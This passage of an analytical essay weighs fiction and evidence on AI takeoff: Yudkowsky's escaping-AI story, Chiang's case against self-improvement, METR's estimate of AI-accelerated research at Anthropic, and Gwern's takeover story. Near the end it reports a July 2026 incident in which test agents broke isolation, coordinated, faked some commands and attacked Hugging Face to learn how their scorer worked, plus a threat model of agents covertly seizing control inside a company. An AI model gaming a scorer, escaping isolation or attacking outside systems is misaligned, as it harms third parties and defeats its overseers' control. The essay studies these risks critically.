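The story puts humans in the position of an AI inside a computer and aliens in ours. The reader follows the escape from the prisoners' side and sees that every step is ordinary science done by people with plenty of time, whereas most stories about an escaping AI take the jailers' side and make the machine's plan look like magic. Yudkowsky even has the aliens' thinkers reassure each other that there is a bound to how much anyone can learn from sensory data, after the reader has seen how little that bound protects them.

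The reversal is clever, but it makes it easy to miss the assumption that a machine could infer as much as a whole civilisation. The prisoners in the story have their own laboratories, centuries of mathematics and ten years to study each frame. A reader who agrees that they would decode the signal has accepted a claim about millions of brilliant people, and extending that claim to a machine requires a further argument.

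### The falling apple

Yudkowsky interrupts the story to give its moral, that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He then imagines a "Bayesian superintelligence", which revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, looking at the world through a webcam. He writes that it would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". Newton's theory might still be the dominant hypothesis, but general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that a single frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

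So he claims that the machine would think of general relativity, not that it could show the theory to be true. A more modest summary, reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, describes a huge team of cryptographers and physicists working out something like Galileo's law, that falling objects accelerate at a constant rate, from one or two frames. That is nearly right. Two positions give one speed, and it takes a third position to show that the speed is changing, although motion blur could supply the second speed instead. Checking that the acceleration is constant takes at least one more measurement.

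Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that repeating a message adds no information. His ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. A program *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−*L*), so simpler explanations start with more weight, and Bayes' rule then updates the weights using the data. Nobody can run the procedure because it needs infinite computing power.

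By this standard the apple claim isn't absurd. If a theory takes 10,000 bits to write down, roughly 10,000 bits of relevant evidence can make up for its low prior probability, and one grid in the story has over four million bits. But a webcam supplies very little evidence relevant to gravity.

### What the frames contain

Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's answer by a fraction of about *GM*/(*rc*²), where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *r* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light:

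(3.99 × 10^14 m³/s²) / (6.37 × 10^6 m × 8.99 × 10^16 m²/s²) ≈ 7 × 10^−10

This is 7 parts in 10 billion, or 0.7 nanometres over a one-metre fall. That is less than the width of a carbon nanotube, while one pixel of the picture covers perhaps a millimetre. The table compares this distance with other things an observer might hope to see during the same fall.

| Effect | Size | In pixels |
|---|---|---|
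| The apple speeds up instead of moving steadily | up to 25 cm | 250 |
| Gravity is weaker higher up | 50 nm | 1/20,000 |
| General relativity corrects Newton | 0.7 nm | 1/1,400,000 |
| Two apples half a metre apart attract each other | 0.003 nm | about 1/400,000,000 |

A better camera would not help. General relativity's correction makes the apple accelerate very slightly more, but an observer who doesn't already know the Earth's mass would record this as a slightly different strength of gravity. Both theories then predict the same frames, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the apple doesn't change the odds between Einstein and Newton.

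Only simplicity then separates the two theories. If the shortest program for general relativity is *k* bits longer than the one for Newton's theory, its odds against Newton stay at 1 to 2^*k*. With *k* = 10 that is about one in a thousand, and a careful reasoner might well keep the theory in mind. With *k* = 100 it is one in 10^30, and the theory is one of a vast number that are equally improbable. The value of *k* depends on the programming language. Einstein's equations fit on one line in the notation of curved geometry, but a program that only animates an apple needs neither theory. The calculation therefore doesn't refute the literal claim, but the claim depends on *k* and hardly at all on observations of the apple.

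titotal, the physicist who looked into diamondoid bacteria, attacked a stronger version of the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). On his reading, the machine would rank Newton's law near the top after three frames, and would find general relativity fairly likely after one picture of an apple and one of grass. He admits that Yudkowsky might only mean that it would invent the equations, but replies that a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's law without deducing it.

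He grants that two pictures of a slightly rotated apple could reveal to the machine that solid objects exist in three dimensions, and that a third could suggest acceleration. After that, he argues, returns diminish quickly, because frame 21 adds little to the first 20. The machine would also learn nothing from a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on.

His best point is that falling apples look like evidence against Newton. Two apples dropped side by side don't visibly move towards each other, though someone who had never heard of the Earth would expect them to if masses attract. They do attract, with a force of about 3 trillionths of a newton, but a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. (His figure for the acceleration caused by this attraction is ten times too low, but a webcam couldn't detect the correct value either.) To measure this kind of attraction in the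 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, which means that the data fit more than one theory. The apple might fall because a huge unseen mass attracts it, because the ground pulls on everything equally, or because the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. But the spaceship theory also helps Yudkowsky's argument, because a mind that took it seriously would have one of Einstein's main clues to general relativity. Einstein began from the observation that someone in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration.

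At the end, titotal reveals that his two test pictures are computer graphics, made by software with no theory of gravity. The test is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky's webcam shows the real world, but it does show that the machine would need some reason to believe that real physics produced its pictures.

### A hypothesis needs less data than a proof

The history of general relativity gives Yudkowsky some support. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry Einstein needed in the 1850s, but Einstein had little data beyond Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew turns by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers first photographed starlight bending around the Sun in 1919, four years after he completed the theory. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that the data were too scarce for Einstein to have generalised from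 them, so he must have jumped to new premises and then deduced their consequences.

If so, a mind can reach a correct theory with much less data than it needs to confirm it. Someone who already has two theories can then look for an experiment that distinguishes them. In 2010 physicists in Colorado raised one of two atomic clocks by 33 centimetres and detected the difference in their rates that general relativity predicts. Someone with the right instrument, and a reason to build it, could measure the effect on a tabletop.

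Thinking can't replace the instrument, though. In information theory this is the data processing inequality. Let *W* be the state of the world, *D* the data and *M* anything that a mind computes from the data alone. Then

*I*(*W*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *D*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Analysis can bring out what the data contain, but it can't add to it.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that even excellent data can predict a chaotic system only for a limited time, because tiny differences grow until they dominate. Suppose an error doubles every day and the first measurement is accurate to one part in a million. The forecast becomes worthless after about 20 days, and making the measurement a thousand times more accurate extends it by only ten days. A superintelligence might find patterns in the chaos that people have missed, but it could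 not recover the details that the measurement didn't capture.

### What the thinking costs

Yudkowsky's humans have as much time to think as they want, and his ideal reasoner has infinite computing power, but a real machine has neither. There are 2^100 programs that are 100 bits long, and 100 bits is only enough for about a dozen characters of text. A computer that performed a billion billion operations a second would need 40,000 years to perform one operation on each program, and every extra bit doubles the time. Any real reasoner has to skip nearly all the hypotheses these programs represent and rely on shortcuts, as people do. Better shortcuts could let it far surpass people, but we can't calculate by how much from the mathematics of the ideal reasoner.

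Running a hypothesis to see what it predicts also takes time. In *Challenge*, a puzzle posted on LessWrong, readers try to find the short program that generated a file. The program is about as long as the solution to an easier, earlier puzzle that readers solved quickly, but it takes nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. Testing a million equally slow guesses one after another would take 19 years. The answer may therefore be out of reach even though it is simple and the data are free of noise.

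A machine can replay a recording as many times as necessary, so it doesn't need to think billions of times faster than people to learn a lot from three frames. It would need that speed to escape in three days. The story combines learning from little data with fast thinking, but a real system could have one without the other.

### Changing the conditions

Researchers now test AI systems in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, a situation close to that of Yudkowsky's humans. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith et al., 2026) contains 22 such worlds, some with hidden particles or forces that vary over time. The AI places particles, watches them move and must then explain the law. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed about a quarter of the worlds on one attempt and half within five. GPT-5.5 predicted the particles' movements more accurately but usually explained them less well, so it often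 found a formula that fitted the data without having the right idea.

Noise made the task much harder in some worlds than in others. In a world with only two particles, explanations got much worse once the noise passed 20%. In a world with 26, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well at 50%, because it noticed the noise and designed experiments to reduce its effect. The webcam's observer can only watch, so it couldn't run such experiments.

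Even without extra noise, the two strongest models that Wiemann and colleagues tested did worse when particles were placed randomly than when the models chose the experiments themselves. A simple case from *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why. When a red ball and a blue ball collide, both change colour. They could be swapping colours, or each could be flipping to the other colour, and repeating the red-blue collision can't settle which. GPT-6-Astra ruled out flipping by colliding two red balls, which stayed red.

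In that study, nobody told the models that a law had changed or asked them to look for one. GPT-6-Astra found the law and supported it properly in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%), and the other eleven models never did. Without the ability to build apparatus, it succeeded in 2 of 42 (4.8%), though with so few successes some of the difference could be chance. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the model usually stopped after about 40. Giving it the task and a clue raised its rate to 28.6%, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in noticing what needs explaining.

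A language model has now noticed an anomaly nobody had mentioned, proposed a law and tested it. The law was far simpler than general relativity, but Zahavy's view that language models are structurally incapable of Einstein's kind of jump now looks too strong. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, reports that models became much better at this kind of work over six months across five virtual worlds, though results were uneven between subjects.

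Other attempts have gone worse. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes a model trained on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system. A language model trained only on text from before 1900 once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly imitated the physics writing of its time. Such a model has far less text to learn from than current systems, so its failure is weak evidence about them.

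All these systems fall far short of the ideal reasoner, as does every physicist so far. The story is a good argument against treating human speed and use of data as a ceiling, since nothing in physics or information theory sets the limit there. But it gives no way to estimate how much closer to the ideal a real machine could get. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will ever come remotely close.

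## "Understand" and its author's case against self-improving machines

In Ted Chiang's 1991 story "Understand", a human becomes superintelligent. Leon Greco, a freelance designer in Boston, nearly drowns under ice, and his doctors give him hormone K, a new drug that regrows damaged neurons. He recovers and then keeps improving. According to the study guide publisher SuperSummary, a checkup shows that he can memorise far more than before, and his doctor's tests then show a huge rise in intelligence. Further injections raise it again. He evades the government agents who pursue him, sees patterns everywhere, and learns to observe and rewrite his own mind. He then loses a mental duel with another patient who has taken the same drug.

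Thirty years after "Understand", Chiang argued in The New Yorker that computers will not make themselves smarter. A user of the forum Tildes who shared the essay found this surprising from someone who had written that story, but added that being able to imagine superintelligence isn't enough to justify believing in it.

Leon's early gains come from taking more of a hormone that other people invented, so they aren't recursive self-improvement. The recursion starts when he understands his own thinking well enough to redesign it. The later part of the plot therefore depends on the premise that a mind can understand itself in that much detail, which Chiang argues against in his essay.

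The story is vague about the trade-offs behind each gain, though Chiang does show some harm. The anonymous *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* mention that Leon comes out of his fourth injection badly bruised from convulsions, with a bloody tongue and a throat raw from screaming, and that hormone K enhances people more if their brain damage was worse. Readers therefore learn who benefits most, but not how much the next dose should add or why the doses keep working. A human brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy and has to fit inside a skull, so it can't add connections forever. Extra connections may not help much anyway, since young children have more synapses (the junctions between neurons) than adults and lose many as they grow up.

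Readers also find it hard to tell how intelligent Leon becomes. His doctors can measure his early gains, but he outgrows their tests, and after that readers have only his word, since he narrates the story. People are poor judges of their own insights. In 1882 the psychologist William James described filling sheet after sheet with writing while breathing nitrous oxide. He was convinced the writing was profound, but found it meaningless once he was sober. The duel is Leon's only later test against an equal, and it shows only which of them wins. Researchers who measure AI have a similar problem when a system gets top marks on every test they have.

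### Good's argument

The essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021) responds to an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

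The first part of this argument holds up fairly well. If people can build a machine much better than they are at building machines, it can probably build something better than itself. But a series of ever better machines doesn't have to lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some scale of ability, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Every machine is better than its predecessor, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good gave no reason in this passage for the improvements to stay large, and no estimate of how long each would take.

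Chiang compares Good with St. Anselm, who argued in the eleventh century that God must exist because a God who didn't exist would not be the greatest being imaginable. He thinks both arguments rely heavily on a definition, and that a definition isn't a good reason to expect an intelligence explosion. He doesn't claim to have shown that one is impossible, and doubts that anybody could.

### Brains and compilers

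Chiang starts with people, using IQ as a convenient single number for intelligence. If intelligence worked as Good supposed, a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone to 350, who could then solve the harder problem of raising someone to 400. But plenty of people have IQs of 130, some have 160, and none of them can raise another person from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier. Perhaps nobody alive is above the necessary threshold. Even if someone with an IQ of 300 were above it, they might only be able to raise others to 200, which would be an amazing feat but would end in a plateau.

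He adds that understanding a mind may require a much bigger mind. Biologists have mapped every connection between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* but still can't fully explain its behaviour, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

Dennett recommended testing an intuition pump by changing its details, and this one changes a lot if the subject is a program instead of a person. Engineers can copy a program a thousand times, alter each copy slightly, test them all and keep the best, which nobody can do with a person. They don't need to understand the winner, just as evolution produced human brains without understanding anything. Chiang considers this reply and says it assumes that intelligent systems have hidden "intelligence knobs", for which he saw few good candidates. But in 2020, the year before his essay, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that language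 models got smoothly and regularly better at predicting text as developers increased their size, data and computing power. These three factors work somewhat like knobs, though increasing them is expensive.

Chiang does discuss speed. He imagines an AI equal to an average programmer, running a hundred times faster than a person for a year. If a human programmer writes a thousand lines of code a day, the AI would write 36.5 million lines in that year, fewer than the 45 million reportedly in Windows XP. But building a smarter AI would take a research breakthrough, which an average programmer might not make in any amount of time.

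His best-known example is the compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions that a computer can run. Suppose a programmer with a slow compiler writes the code for a better one, which she has to translate with the old one. The result, CompilerOne, produces fast programs but is itself slow, because the old compiler made it. She then feeds CompilerOne its own source code and gets CompilerTwo, which produces fast programs and also runs fast. The software has improved itself. But if she repeats the step, she only gets another copy of CompilerTwo.

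It stops because the source code never changes. CompilerOne and CompilerTwo follow the same rules at different speeds, so they turn the same input into the same output. A better compiler requires new ideas in the source code, and for decades those ideas came from people. The analogy therefore applies to an AI that can only run its own design faster, but not to one that can write a better design. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported a small example of the second kind. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, rewrote a piece of code used in training those models and made it 23% faster. This cut total training time by 1%, so the feedback loop existed but was very weak.

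Chiang also uses compilers to argue that a mind meant for every possible situation would be hard to optimise. Programmers can optimise a program more thoroughly when they know what it is for. A compiler that only handles image processing can match or beat human programmers at that job, but a general-purpose compiler usually does worse than they do. He therefore asks defenders of an intelligence explosion for evidence other than specialised successes such as chess. That was a fair request in 2021. Language models have since improved at many different tasks at once, which is some evidence, though nobody has shown how far such improvement can go.

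### A community of copies

Chiang accepts one kind of recursive self-improvement, that of whole civilisations. People today aren't born cleverer than people were ten thousand years ago, but they inherit tools for thinking, such as Arabic numerals, and use them to invent more. Isaac Newton invented calculus, and later generations gained more from it than he did. James Watson and Francis Crick worked for decades after they published the structure of DNA in 1953, but other people worked out how to sequence DNA and how to copy it cheaply. Chiang thinks AI versions of the pair running at a hundred times normal speed would probably have achieved less than the world's molecular biologists did.

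This is a fair objection to Good's wording, since he compared his machine with any single person, and no single person designs a modern computer. But the researchers might be programs too.

Chiang raises this question himself and answers "Possibly". He asks how large a population it would take to staff another Manhattan Project. Only one person in several thousand can get a doctorate in physics, so he suggests that developers might have to create several thousand human-level AIs to get one that could do so. To match all of humanity's innovation, they might need close to eight billion.

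This estimate doesn't account for copying software. Suppose one AI in 3,000 is a good physicist. By Chiang's reasoning, a laboratory that wants 1,000 physicists has to create 3 million AIs. If it can copy the good one, it only has to create 3,000 AIs to find it, then make 999 copies. Human societies have to educate every physicist from birth, while an AI company pays for training once and then only for running the copies. The copies can also divide up a problem and read each other's results, which is much of what Chiang says a research community does.

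Copies might lack variety. A thousand copies of Crick would share his blind spots, and if he was never going to think of a cheap way to copy DNA, the other 999 might not have thought of it either. Different instructions and reading would make the copies diverge somewhat, but not obviously enough to replace a world of people with different educations and obsessions. So the reply refutes Chiang's arithmetic but doesn't fully refute his point about communities.

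Other replies came from outside academia. In *Until Its Time Comes*, the science fiction writer Jetse de Vries mostly agrees that self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation, but objects that there is "more than one way to Rome". *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blog post, more bluntly calls the essay a layman's understanding of the subject, though its writer admits he may have got some things wrong too.

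Each side has a good analogy for an AI company that uses its own models. The company might resemble a compiler, which stops after one improvement, or a research community, which keeps improving. Neither analogy comes with a rate, so somebody has to measure how fast the models are improving to find out which one fits.

### Measurements at Anthropic

The most detailed attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that build them, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal records of test scores, computing power, staffing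 and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of the models.

The public part of the estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

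METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause this. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which agrees with the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives from METR's figures. The 80% estimate is also the hardest number to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

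The scores are still better evidence than the opinions of the company's staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey on AI use and concluded that it revealed little about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. The scores have a weakness too, because Anthropic's models are approaching full marks on more and more of the tests.

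Anthropic has also shared a graph showing how the percentage of its research tasks at various levels of automation has changed over time, and Lifland and colleagues use it in their forecasts. But these percentages don't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly, the rest would still take people as long as before, so the whole job would go only a third faster. For a bigger speed-up, AI would have to help with the rest too.

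### What the figures do to Chiang's case

A doubled rate of progress requires much more than a doubling of researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better models come from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. The growth in computing power didn't speed up, so she estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and experiments use computing power as well. In her simple model the two matter equally:

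rate of finding improvements ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so she estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the present speed-up in labour is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

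Cotra imagines every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This resembles Chiang's programmer locked in a room for a century, except that the researchers can talk to each other, which Chiang thought the programmer lacked.

If METR is right about the cause, the result counts against Chiang's argument from IQ, because models that can't replace the best researchers are helping to make better models, even though nobody fully understands how either generation works. The result also weakens the compiler analogy, since Anthropic's models kept getting better while the company used them in its research, whereas compiling CompilerTwo with itself a second time brings no further improvement.

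The evidence fits Chiang's view of civilisation better. Bot Mutiny notes METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". For now people are doing research with much better tools, which is how Chiang said progress happens. The evidence gives less support to his claim that the real benefits come when everyone has the tools, because METR measured the acceleration inside one company that uses models it hasn't released. The scores also don't settle his doubts about generality, since they come from tasks with clear answers and METR isn't sure how they relate to messier work.

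### Whether the acceleration continues

Some readers of the assessment doubt that AI assistance caused the change. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then for anyone to credit them with the speedup. Anthropic's models show a single change of similar size in late 2025, so perhaps the same training method produced its gains later there. METR's reasons for favoring AI assistance as the explanation are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how well they answer this objection.

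dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that another story fits quite well. Anthropic's largest models, called Mythos, might have brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the one before. A jump happens once, while a steeper trend goes on adding points every year, so this reading implies less progress in future than METR's does.

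Even if AI did cause the speed-up, progress might not keep accelerating. Tom Davidson is one of the Forethought researchers who classified the feedback loops relevant to "Tinker". In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, which he thinks "could go either way". The doubling refutes the view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in computing power. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, when researchers have many more ideas than they have the computing power to test. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks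 that METR examined.

A hypothetical example shows how little one year of data can settle. The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which makes the earlier trend about 15. Suppose the rate jumped to 29 in October 2025 and stayed there, so that models gained 29 points in each of the next two years. If the rate instead started at 15 and grew steadily, it would have to more than triple each year to give the same 29 points in the first year, and the gain in the second year would be about 96 points. During the first year, the two curves never differ by much more than four points. That gap would be hard to detect, because two versions of what seems to be the same model can differ by nearly two points on this index, and Anthropic produces only a handful of models a year.

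A reader who has just finished "Understand" may find the 96 points plausible, and a reader of Chiang's essay may expect 29 or fewer, but neither the story's hormone K nor the essay's compiler is evidence about the rate. The scores of the models that Anthropic trains by October 2027 should easily distinguish the two curves, if the tests are still hard enough to show the difference.

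## "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World": a fast takeoff from known machine learning

Chiang had to invent a drug to make Leon superintelligent. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning on his own website, tried to depict a very fast takeoff using only effects that researchers had already observed in neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal values. He links to papers and articles throughout the story.

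The chapters have titles like "1 Second", "1 Hour" and "1 Week". A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an experiment to satisfy a reviewer who wants error bars, then goes out drinking. The experiment, HQU, is an evolutionary search that generates many learning systems, tests them on a huge range of tasks, and gives more computing power to those that earn the most reward, the numerical score that training is meant to raise. Overnight, one system makes a small lucky improvement that compounds. At three in the morning it forms a concept of itself as an agent in a world, and works out that its reward comes from software it could alter. The jump appears as a tiny bump on the monitoring graphs, which nobody is watching.

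The system escapes through the internet access that its developers gave it for training, steals money and computing power, and spreads to about a billion devices. It uses them to train a successor that matches or beats the best humans at almost everything. This takes about a week, and humanity is extinct by the end of the month.

In one subplot, a national laboratory has a much larger AI than HQU. Its builders made it safe by splitting it into weak parts that communicate only in messages people can read. It notices the danger and recommends an immediate shutdown, but its managers run it again to rule out a false alarm, and they lose the day doing so. If safety depends on people reading every step, the system can move only as fast as they do. This consequence follows whether or not an AI could ever do what HQU does.

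### Four of the links

In the LessWrong discussion of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a reader called Jiro dismissed the story's links as a Gish gallop, the debating trick of making more weak arguments than anyone can answer. Another reader replied that the links support successive steps of a single argument, whereas a Gish gallop jumps between separate ones. Rob Bensinger suggested that a critic click on the first few references and say what is wrong with each. This section applies that kind of check to four steps of the plot.

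The story cites AlphaZero to explain how HQU could learn so much in one night. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level in less than a day, as David Silver and colleagues reported in 2017. It played millions of games against itself, using about 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. This was possible because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and very fast, and every game has a clear winner. HQU also has to learn programming, web browsing and human language, which are much harder to simulate and score. AlphaZero is good evidence that a program can master a board game in one night, but only weak evidence that it could learn these other skills as quickly.

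The story cites MuZero, a later DeepMind program, as a precedent for a network that learns to do tree search internally, exploring possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. A reader called LGS objected that MuZero's programmers had written the search in by hand. nostalgebraist answered that MuZero's training teaches the network to predict what the search will recommend, so the network might learn a kind of search of its own, though he conceded that this was debatable. Gwern changed the link to a page that collects many papers on MuZero. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues provided better evidence from a strong chess network that chose moves without a search program. They found that, while choosing a move, the network internally represented the best move it could make on its next turn. The original citation didn't support the story's claim, but the claim now looks roughly right, at least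 for chess.

HQU becomes self-aware when it suddenly "groks" a set of tasks. The word refers to work by Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained small networks on a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. In their best-known example, the network got its training examples right within about a thousand steps but kept failing on new ones. After nearly a million steps, it suddenly got those right too. The two cases share little besides suddenness, because the network in the story acquires a general idea of itself and its situation, whereas Power's networks only got better at the arithmetic they were already practising.

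The final link concerns scaling laws, the kind of regularity that Kaplan and colleagues found in language models. In the story, the AI researches scaling and finds a training method that finishes decades of work in days, which is about a thousandfold speedup if twenty years are cut to one week. In March 2022, the month Gwern posted the story, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Their model, with 70 billion adjustable values, beat one with 280 billion that had used the same computing power. Research on scaling can therefore find worthwhile efficiency gains, as the plot requires, but this one was far smaller than a thousandfold.

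### Good parts and an unsupported whole

Even if later research closed all four gaps, the plot wouldn't follow. It needs these effects to occur in the same system, in the right order and within days, and none of the four lines of research tested that. One reader who knew most of the papers couldn't work out how HQU's parts fitted together, including whether the system that understands the world was one short-lived run or the product of the whole search. He also asked why slightly simpler systems hadn't already taken over, if computing was so cheap that a researcher could run vast numbers of these learners for a reviewer. This is a strong objection to the plot's suddenness, because the cheap computing that makes HQU possible would also have made its predecessors powerful, and people would probably have had years to notice.

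The story's estimate of computing power has a similar weakness. HQU runs for a day on 4,096 chips, each worth at least eight ordinary devices. Later the AI devotes half of its billion devices to research for a week:

(500,000,000 × 7) / (4,096 × 8) ≈ 107,000

This agrees with Gwern's figure of a 100,000-fold increase, but it counts a billion scattered devices as though they were in one building. Devices that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, and slow connections leave them waiting. A reader who had written software for supercomputers thought HQU, running on scattered cloud computers, wouldn't come within a factor of 100,000 of its original performance. A loss that large across the billion devices would cancel the gain.

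He was probably too pessimistic. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion adjustable values on machines spread over three continents, and the chips spent most of their time on useful work. But the company used at most 14 machines at a time, each with eight top-end chips, whereas Gwern's network includes smartphones. A hundredfold slowdown would stretch the AI's week of research to almost two years, and a 100,000-fold slowdown would stretch it to about 1,900. The speed of the takeoff therefore depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, which can't be worked out from the papers about learning and search.

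Manufacturing is another bottleneck, as it was for the protein chips in "Tinker". Several readers asked how the AI would build anything new once it controlled the internet. Gwern answered that it could kill people by triggering a nuclear war and by having commercial laboratories make the DNA for new plagues. One reader replied that the AI would then have to keep mines, power stations and chip factories running with whatever robots people had left behind. He thought this would take years and could fail at any point.

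Gwern's website hides the links until the reader reaches the end of the story. He wanted people to read it once thinking that the jargon was made up, and then find out that much of it was real. This is a good way to unsettle somebody who is sure that the whole subject is nonsense, but the surprise of finding a real paper behind an absurd phrase can also make the whole plot seem better supported than it is. One admiring reader, overwhelmed by the number of links, wrote that every one led to a clear example of feasibility.

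### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

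Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't switched on such a check. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

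| | Gwern's story | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Permanent control of its own reward | A passing score on a test |
| Participants | Copies and descendants of one system | About 1,200 separate agents, mostly running one internal OpenAI model |
| Speed | About a week from escape to a superhuman successor | Two to three days from the first message to the attack |
| Scale | A billion devices | Hugging Face's servers and some other systems |
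| Outcome | Human extinction | Hugging Face cut off access, and the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer by 13 July |

The closest match is in the motive. HQU knows that people would call its plan cheating but carries on because it cares only about the reward. METR found that the real agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and most of those active at the time joined anyway. In both cases the system also misused a network connection its developers provided for ordinary work.

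The agents were much less single-minded than HQU. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a sprawling hierarchy, in which the agent that set up the message board handed its work to a successor with a larger budget. A commenter on the investigation's LessWrong page quotes the reasoning of an agent that refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. The commenter wanted the agent's name published so that people could honour it. About 7% of the records that METR examined contained faked commands, but Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

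The biggest difference is that the agents improved their tools and shared what they had learned, but nothing in METR's main findings suggests that they built a better AI, which a takeoff would require. The outcome is also less certain than the table implies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the outside review to the events of 7 to 13 July. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that.

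Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is not much reassured by the attack's failure. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating people knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. But she fears a different route from Gwern's. Agents would establish a hidden presence inside an AI company, recruit newer models, and gradually gain control as the company handed over more of its work.

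### What a prediction would have needed

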